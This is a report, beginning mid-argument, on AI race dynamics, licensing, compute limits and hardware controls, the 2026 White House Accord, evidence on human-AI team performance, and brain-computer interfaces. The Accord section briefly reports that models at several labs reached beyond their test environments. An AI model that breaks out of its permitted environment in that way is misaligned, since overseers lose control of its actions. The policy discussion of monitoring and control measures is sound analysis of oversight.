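Each developer does better by building agents whatever its rival does, so both build them and get 4 each, although both would have got 10 by holding back. A regulator that catches a defector with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F* makes restraint the better choice as long as *pF* is greater than 5. With a penalty of 20, the regulator has to catch more than one defector in four.

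Aguirre disputes the payoff of 15. He argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, so the winner of the race would lose control along with everyone else. If the true payoff is below 10, nobody gains by defecting first. Each side then only needs to know that the other is holding back, which makes treaties much easier to keep.

Much therefore depends on whether the people in charge agree with Aguirre, and fear alone may not be enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, which also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company can believe such a warning and still race if it expects others to build the dangerous system anyway and thinks it would be more careful.

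Aguirre points out that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, though they probably could. The comparison with AI is weak, because a supersoldier takes nearly 20 years to grow and has no commercial market. Aguirre concedes that outsiders have a poor record of preventing great powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

Within one country, legal liability could make defection less attractive. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so their developers would pay for any harm even without proof of negligence. Every company responsible for a system would share the liability, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The think tank interface suggests classifying agents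 by autonomy as a first step towards deciding who is liable for them.

Legislators could clarify liability quickly because they would not first have to write detailed technical standards. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent against a disaster whose damages would be many times the company's assets. For risks of that size, Aguirre relies on licensing, under which regulators approve a system before it can harm anyone.

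### What inspectors could check

Aguirre would back up the licences with limits on computing, because inspectors can measure computing but cannot see how autonomous a data centre's models are. No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. When he published the essay in March 2025, no developer had yet built a model that exceeded the training limit, so it would not have taken a product away from anyone. The longer the limit is delayed, the more likely it is to affect existing products.

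The speed limit would affect some systems much more than others. By Aguirre's estimates, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the limit would let it run about 30,000 times faster. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, needed roughly 10²⁰ operations per second to solve abstract puzzles as quickly as a person, so the limit would have held it to about human speed on those puzzles.

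Enforcement is more practical than it sounds because the supply chain is so narrow. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips themselves. Manufacturers could build the controls into the hardware, much as Apple lets owners lock a stolen phone remotely:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres.
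- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A chip could stop after a set amount of work unless it received a new permit, so regulators could shut down a model by withholding the permit.

Aguirre proposes that the United States first ask companies to pause the largest training runs, then require licences, and warn other countries that the pause would end unless they took similar steps. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips. He thinks governments have a selfish reason to join, since a superintelligence that nobody controls would take power from both the Chinese Communist Party and the US government.

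The plan's main weakness is that algorithms keep improving. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improve at that rate, they will need about 98 times less computing after five years, and a developer who stays within the limit will be able to build a model that would once have taken about 10²⁹ operations. The agency could keep lowering the limit, but chips also get cheaper, so it would eventually have to regulate fairly ordinary computers. Limits on computing could delay superintelligence by some years, which is about all Aguirre claims for them.

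### Models that nobody can recall

Licences and permits work best while a developer keeps its model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it in a loop with tools and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If regulators later decide the model is too dangerous, they can punish the developer but cannot retrieve the copies. Aguirre would therefore not exempt open models, and would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

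A developer can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous knowledge out of it, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

Leaving a subject out of a model's training is a more durable safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because a user cannot talk it into revealing what it never learned. But a model trained without material on hacking may still be good at it, because hacking relies heavily on programming and reasoning, which developers have strong reasons to keep. Suppose a company's previous model scored 30 per cent on a hacking test and its new one would score 90. If leaving out the material lowers the new score to 80, the omission undoes only a sixth of the improvement. A determined group could also retrain the published model on the missing material. Leaving out one subject also makes a model only slightly less general, and no less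 autonomous.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt at restraint in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although Suleyman has talked about limits.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report the results to an independent committee of the board. They should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

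The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls, and try to convene a board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

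The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, though the text acknowledges that laws may follow. Newsday reported that an executive order earlier in the year lets the government examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees.

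The accord could still do some good. An outside auditor may notice a problem that a company has missed or ignored, and a board that has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance in court. A licensing system would also need auditors and internal standards, so a later law could build on them.

But the accord doesn't limit generality, and it limits autonomy only where a model does something its developer did not intend. A company could build Aguirre's expert-level research agent, give it broad access to the internet and still meet every deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Basu reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life.

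## Do people working with AI outperform AI alone?

People working with AI outperform AI alone on some tasks, mainly those where people are still better than the AI. Once the AI is clearly better, adding a person more often makes the result worse. In chess, this shift took less than 20 years.

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 75 per cent of tumours, an AI finds 90 per cent, and the two together find 85 per cent. The AI has augmented the radiologist, but the hospital would find more tumours by using the AI alone.

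People therefore stay competitive on the quality of their work only if there is synergy. Without it, they may still have jobs because AI is scarce or expensive, or because the law requires a person, but cheaper AI or a new law could end those jobs.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a person and an AI answer a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.9), both are wrong on 2 per cent, and they disagree on the other 26 per cent. When they disagree, the person looks again and picks the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Together they are right on 72 + 0.8 × 26 = 92.8 per cent of questions, more than either alone.

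If the AI is instead right 99 per cent of the time, both team members are right on 79.2 per cent of questions and they disagree on 20.6 per cent. The team then scores 79.2 + 0.8 × 20.6 = 95.7 per cent, which is better than before but below the 99 per cent the AI would score alone.

Adding a person now makes the results worse than the AI's alone. The AI is right in 96 per cent of their disagreements, so someone who picks correctly 80 per cent of the time will overrule it too often.

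| AI alone | Team | How often the person must settle disagreements correctly to match the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 69% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 83% |
| 99% | 95.7% | 96% |

With these numbers, synergy ends when the AI is about 94 per cent accurate. Even with an AI that never made a mistake, the team would score only 96 per cent. A faster link between the person and the AI, such as a brain implant, would not change this unless it also improved the person's choices.

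The example assumes that the person answers before seeing the AI's answer, and settles disagreements equally well however good the AI is. It also makes a bigger assumption, that their errors are independent. If the 90 per cent AI failed only on questions that the person also got wrong, the AI would be right in every disagreement, and no team could beat it. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested its theory on image labelling. Teams gained 2.1 per cent when the partners' confidence tracked their accuracy similarly well, and 5.8 per cent when the partners differed most in this respect.

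Kelly and colleagues found that people and language models tend to fail on different questions, which makes combining them more useful. But seeing the AI's answer can lead people to repeat its mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent.

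Synergy also has to be worth its cost. The team with 92.8 per cent accuracy makes 28 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than its AI alone. If the person costs £10 a case, including them saves money only when an average error costs more than about £360.

### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played Veselin Topalov in the first "Advanced Chess" match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a computer running the chess program Fritz 5, and the match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website. Five years earlier, Vinge had proposed letting teams of humans and computers into tournaments.

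Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted teams of people and machines, known as centaurs. Shoresh (2024) reports in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Kasparov concluded from the 2005 event that weak players could beat strong players by using their computers better.

According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), people in centaur chess mostly decided which program to follow when two programs disagreed, and seldom added their own chess judgement. Engines then became so strong that a person's choice stopped helping. Where the choice between engines still matters, another program now makes it.

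Nobody seems to have recorded exactly when the advantage ended. *AI in Chess* (2026), from the same personal website, puts it at about 2014, best treated as a rough guess. It also puts the best engine 820 points above the best human on the Elo rating scale. With that gap, the human would be expected to score less than 1 per cent of the available points in a match.

Chess has fixed rules, an agreed goal and millions of practice games, so engines could improve at it unusually fast. Most jobs are messier, so the period when people working with AI outperform AI alone may last longer in them. But the chess teams lost their advantage only because the engines kept improving.

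### Experiments up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best baseline for other tasks. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results are in standard deviations, so +0.5 means the team did better by half the typical spread of scores.

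| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

So teams usually achieved augmentation but not synergy. One study in the pool tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 and the team 69. People scored 81 per cent at identifying birds, the AI 73 and the team 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. On the assumptions of the worked example, people correctly settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the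 AI about birds, but only about 60 per cent of those about hotel reviews, where they needed to settle 69 per cent correctly to match the AI's accuracy.

These averages describe past systems more than they predict how future ones will perform. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and results varied enormously between experiments. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is only one way to work together. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The analysis also left out tasks that neither can do alone.

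### Stronger models

A 2024 trial gave doctors GPT-4 to help diagnose difficult written cases. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92, so the doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that was better than they were at diagnosing these cases. Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis.

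*AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 experiment on ordering stock, had a more positive result. A standard formula recommended an order, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. Averaged over three scenarios, this team scored 0.534, while the formula paired with only a person or only a language model scored at most 0.484. This 10 per cent gain is synergy between a person and a language model, though the experiment covered only one task.

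Breast screening has much larger studies. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists with AI also did 44 per cent fewer readings.

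The Swedish trial is excellent evidence of augmentation, but it cannot show synergy because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. Other research suggests that AI alone can match a single radiologist, but *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI and radiologists, notes that this evidence comes mainly from old scans or from collections with unusually many cancers.

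A British study shows the benefits and drawbacks of human checks more directly. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with a Google AI on past scans from 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers then settled disputed cases, as they do in practice, and at one centre they reviewed every proposed recall. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer in the following 39 months.

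This human review cut false alarms from 11.8 to 3.2 per cent, which would have spared about 3,900 healthy women further tests. It also cut the share of cancers flagged from 65 to 49 per cent, so about 117 fewer women with cancer were flagged. In 93 cases, the reviewers overruled an AI that had been right to flag a woman, and 80 of those cancers were found only later. Following up the AI's flags might still have missed some of them, because in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. Warren and colleagues hope that reviewers would overrule an AI less often if it explained itself better. That may be optimistic, since explanations made no significant difference in the earlier experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

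### Software developers

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, so people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

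In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools. Unlike the first, it estimated that AI saved time. Ten developers from the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by an outside analyst who writes as TFD, supports METR's view that the figures are too low. TFD estimates a 6 per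 cent speed-up overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, which are the tasks they were likely to hold back.

The slowdown found in early 2025 therefore no longer describes current AI tools, though the lesson about self-assessment still holds. Neither experiment tested an AI working alone, so they measure only how AI affects people's work. Agents can now finish long programming tasks by themselves, so researchers should compare their performance with that of people using AI. People probably still add a good deal to open-ended research, where METR and Epoch AI found models weak.

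### What reliance does to skill

A person who relies on AI may lose the skills needed to correct it. In the worked example, suppose the person settles 70 per cent of disagreements correctly instead of 80. The team's accuracy then falls from 92.8 to 90.2 per cent, barely above the 90 per cent the AI achieves alone.

The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI.

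A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study did not randomly assign anyone. Margondai and colleagues list the published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, including detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

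A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while using AI, but kept no clear benefit after the period ended.

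The Norwegian result is reassuring but not decisive. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better without it, but *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* included only six doctors.

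Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how AI affects learning a new skill rather than keeping an old one. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

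Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite among 211 students who had 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several more experiments, and the results are mixed:

| Participants | Unaided performance after using AI | When tested |
|---|---|---|
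| 52 programmers | 17 points lower | At once |
| 211 university students | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 points higher | At once, then after a week |
| About 1,000 school pupils, ordinary chatbot | 17% lower | In a later exam |
| The same trial, chatbot that gave hints | No detectable loss | In a later exam |
| 120 people using a chatbot freely | 11 points lower | After 45 days |

The way people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. Programmers who let the chatbot write or fix their code scored between 24 and 39 per cent on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, while those who asked for explanations scored between 65 and 86 per cent. These groups had only two to seven members each. The programmers also chose their own approach, so curiosity may explain both the requests for explanations and the higher scores. The trial with school pupils is more convincing because it randomly assigned the two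 kinds of chatbot. It suggests developers can avoid much of the harm by making a tutor that does not give pupils the answer.

The time people spend on a task also matters. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment spent as long on the work with AI as without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), by contrast, students with AI finished one task in 5.9 minutes, while those without it took 11.4. Two days later, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The study had only 55 participants, and failing to recall code does not show that a student cannot write it.

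Almost all this evidence covers minutes or weeks, not the decades of a career. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, which is some reassurance about older technologies. Aviation is a closer parallel to supervising AI. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill, but get worse at noticing what is happening and diagnosing failures. Airlines make pilots practise to counter this, and hospitals could do the same with their staff. The problem would be harder to fix if a whole society stopped practising, because nobody would be left to teach the skills.

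### Goals, judgement, trust and accountability

A common reply is that even if AI does the work better, people will keep an advantage in setting goals, exercising judgement, earning trust and taking responsibility. This reply mixes things people do better than AI with things a person does because other people want it or the law requires it.

Setting goals is the most secure of these, because AI cannot outperform a person at having her own preferences. But a company needs few people to set its goals, and much of what managers call goal-setting is also prediction. A drug company choosing which disease to work on is partly deciding what it values and partly guessing which drug will succeed, and AI may become better at the guessing.

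Judging whether work is good is an ability like any other. People may use it less as AI improves. In an experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

Trust can reflect a preference that has little to do with ability. A patient may want to hear a cancer diagnosis from a person even if a chatbot is more accurate. That preference could protect doctors' jobs for a long time, though it protects the work of talking with patients more than the work of reading scans.

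Law and custom determine whether a human must be accountable for an AI's work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to insist on it however capable AI becomes. They may be right, but a legal duty to supervise does not make anyone good at supervising. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. An employer can test a supervisor by slipping known errors into the AI's work and counting how many she catches. A doctor who catches few does not make patients safer by signing off on the AI's work, even if they can sue her for its mistakes.

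The law does not always require human involvement either. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the results. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87 per cent of cases, enough to meet the targets set for its approval in the United States.

Many people still want to play chess against other people, and to watch people play, even though machines are better at it. Chess.com has about 250 million users, any of whom could be beaten by an engine on a phone. People use an engine when they only want to know the best move.

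## Can brain-computer interfaces keep people competitive?

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) probably cannot keep people competitive with AI that continues to improve quickly. A BCI is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. The best implants let paralysed people hold conversations through a computer, or move a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse. But nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person faster or more intelligent. People also spend much of their time with AI thinking, which a faster connection doesn't speed up.

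### The argument for merging with AI

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, is the best-known advocate of merging people with AI. His argument has three premises:

1. Slow communication holds people back more than slow thinking does.
2. Implants can make communication between brains and computers thousands of times faster.
3. With a fast enough connection, a person shares in an AI's abilities, so whenever the AI improves, the person does too.

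Musk made the case in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He calculated that people communicate less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody says or types that many words. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He said that for an AI that can exchange trillions of bits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a million bits per second within five years.

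Musk considers people cyborgs already because they do so much with phones and laptops. In his view, the older limbic parts of the brain produce desires, the cortex works out how to satisfy them, and computers are a third layer that serves the other two. An implant would connect this third layer to the brain as closely as the first two are connected to each other.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2017 blog post that a merger between humans and machines was probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Kurzweil's version relies most on the third premise, because the computers would do some of the thinking as well as carry messages.

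### How an implant works

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since a swimming accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Before the implant, he had operated a computer with a stick in his mouth. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

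Each electrode picks up electrical activity from the neurons next to it. How often a neuron in the motor cortex fires depends on the movement a person intends, so one electrode may record a burst when Arbaugh imagines moving his hand to the right, and a different electrode may do so when he imagines moving it left. A program called a decoder turns these patterns into cursor movements. To calibrate it, the user imagines moving towards targets on a screen, so the software can match each recorded pattern to the intended movement.

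The decoder's calibration degrades because neural signals drift. A neuron that fired 10 times a second at rest on Monday may fire 15 times a second on Tuesday, and an uncorrected decoder would decode the difference as an intention to move.

Speech implants use more steps. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a team at the University of California, Davis, built for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement:

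1. The man tries to speak. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record activity in the area that controls the muscles of speech.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting.
3. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen. He can correct them by moving a cursor or his eyes, and the computer can read them aloud in an imitation of his old voice.

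He still has to compose each sentence and try to say it, as he did before he fell ill, and the implant replaces only the muscles. That is enough to restore speech, but the merger argument depends on a device that can read thoughts before a person has put them into words.

### Counting bits

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click on it. The score is

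bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. The logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to pick out the right square, and wrong clicks count against the player because in real use somebody would have to undo them.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for its interface. On a grid of 900 squares, where a correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, this score would mean about 1.15 net correct clicks a second. Neuralink engineer Bliss Chapman, using a mouse, made about 100 correct clicks a minute on a grid of 1,225 squares. That works out at 17.1 bits per second, which matches the record ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives for him.

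Scores from different tests are not comparable, even when they are all in bits per second. Chapman scored 17 with a mouse, while volunteers in the 2026 study *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* scored only about 5 or 6 with one. That study graded targets by difficulty and calculated the rate differently. A laboratory could therefore triple a device's apparent speed by changing the test.

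### What implants have done for patients

One participant holds the Neuralink record. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) notes that nobody has checked it independently and that the company has not published it in a peer-reviewed journal. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian et al., 2017) shows that academic groups were working on cursors and typing for people with paralysis long before Neuralink operated on anyone, so there are established ways to publish such a result.

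Neuralink's way of dealing with drifting signals may be the more useful part of the announcement. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its participants, without labels for what each person intended, so that it could find patterns that stay stable over time. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that some participants now need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. The company also showed a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes an academic model built on the same idea, but with 2,000 hours of recordings.

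Later that month Neuralink announced first results from VOICE, its speech trial. One person with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. If errors are independent, a ten-word sentence comes out entirely right about 55 per cent of the time. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 was the average speed or the peak, or whether the participant was reading prepared sentences. The article also compares the result with those of university teams that got there earlier:

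| Team | Participant | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (2023) | One person with ALS | 62 | 23.8% of words wrong |
| UC San Francisco (2023) | One severely paralysed woman | 78 | Not given in the comparison |
| UC Davis (2026) | One man with ALS, at home for 19 months | 56 | Under 1% of words wrong in the best tests with set sentences |
| Neuralink (2026) | One person with ALS, first week | 75 | 5.8% of words wrong |

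The UC Davis result is the most impressive of these because it comes from daily life. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies the participant as Casey Harrell. He used the implant for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, communicated 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. After his carers spent about 20 minutes setting it up each day, he could use it for up to 19 hours.

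Daily life was also harder than the tests. Card and colleagues report that the decoder got more than 99 per cent of words right when Harrell repeated sentences from a screen. In his own conversations, 53 per cent of sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, and 26 per cent were mostly right. He marked strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake, and often ran several sentences together, which gave each combined sentence more chances to contain an error. Still, comparisons between implants need to distinguish word accuracy in tests from sentence accuracy in conversation.

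Tests on animals have produced much higher rates. Paradromics, another implant company, reports that its Connexus device can transfer more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This preclinical benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, not whether a person could make choices fast enough to use that capacity. Comparing it with Neuralink's 11.32 bits per second therefore doesn't show that Paradromics is 18 times ahead.

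On 25 November 2026, Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the large final study a company normally needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant. Neuralink had not said how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

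### Healthy people

All the implants described so far restore something a person has lost. The closest thing to evidence of enhancement is Neuralink's claim that a score of 11.32 bits per second is higher than most people without a motor impairment achieve. This may well be true of that game, and the score is remarkable for a paralysed person. But it is well below Chapman's score with a mouse, and it is weak evidence of what a healthy person would gain, since she could use a mouse without having brain surgery.

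Devices that don't need surgery are far behind. In the Brainfingers study, the volunteers could use both hands, and the mouse was at least ten times faster than the BCI, which reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second. The first version of Meta's Brain2Qwerty, published in 2025, worked out what healthy volunteers were typing from the magnetic fields around their heads, and got about a third of the characters wrong on average. The volunteers were pressing real keys at the time, so even perfect decoding would only have matched the keyboard. The system also needed a scanner the size of a small room.

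Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink could consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used the device for years at minimal risk, though he hopes to give paralysed people better-than-normal abilities before then. Neuralink had implanted just over 30 people by November 2026. Even if LINK goes well, thousands of people are unlikely to have years of experience with the device before the 2030s, and some of the forecasts described earlier put superhuman AI before 2028.

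Speed has also grown more slowly than Musk hoped. Arbaugh's best score was 8.5 bits per second when Musk talked about reaching a million bits per second. The record rose by about a third over the next two years. It would have to rise nearly 90,000-fold in the remaining three years to meet Musk's date.

Adding electrodes probably won't close that gap. Chapman said in the same interview that control improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of recording channels. If a device with 1,000 channels carries 10 bits per second, and each tenfold increase in channels adds 3, a device with a million channels would carry 19. More channels do make the decoder more reliable and let it recognise more kinds of imagined movement, such as wiggling the big toe to switch windows. Chapman guessed that the limit for the grid game was between 20 and 40 bits per second, because the player's eyes and reaction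 time would limit performance even with a perfect connection.

### Ten bits per second

Musk's first premise is that people think much faster than they can communicate. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, offer the best-known evidence against it. They estimated how fast people process information in many tasks and kept getting about 10 bits per second.

Their method counts only the choices that affect the result. Pressing a key harder, for example, adds nothing because the text stays the same. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at about 10 bits per second. On the same assumptions, Harrell's 56 words a minute carry about 5 bits per second, and ordinary conversation at 150 words a minute carries 12 or 13. Speech implants are therefore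 already within a factor of three of normal speech. Closing that gap would be a great benefit to patients, but it would not take anyone beyond the human range.

The senses take in far more information than people use to choose their actions. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* retraces the calculation for one eye, whose roughly 6 million cone cells each send about 270 bits per second, or about 1.6 billion in total. A copy-typist's brain reduces this to the roughly ten bits per second needed to choose the next key.

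A defender of the merger could reply that this shows only that people communicate slowly. Typing speed depends on fingers, and the thoughts behind it may be much faster. An architect may feel that she can see a whole building in her mind, even though drawing it takes her a week.

The reply has some force. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that the existing estimates all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain. But in some of the tasks Zheng and Meister considered, the hands are not obviously the bottleneck. Memorising digits, for example, is about as slow as typing them. And if the architect could picture the building in as much detail as it seems, she should be able to say how many windows the third floor has without working it out.

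Jiang suspects that the inner stream is not much faster, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet many of their rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles in all mammals work at similar speeds. A brain that made plans a thousand times faster than its body could carry them out would have had little use for most of them. This is a plausible evolutionary argument, not a measurement, and the question is still open. The best test would be an implant that let someone make meaningful choices at, say, 100 bits per second, but nobody has reported one.

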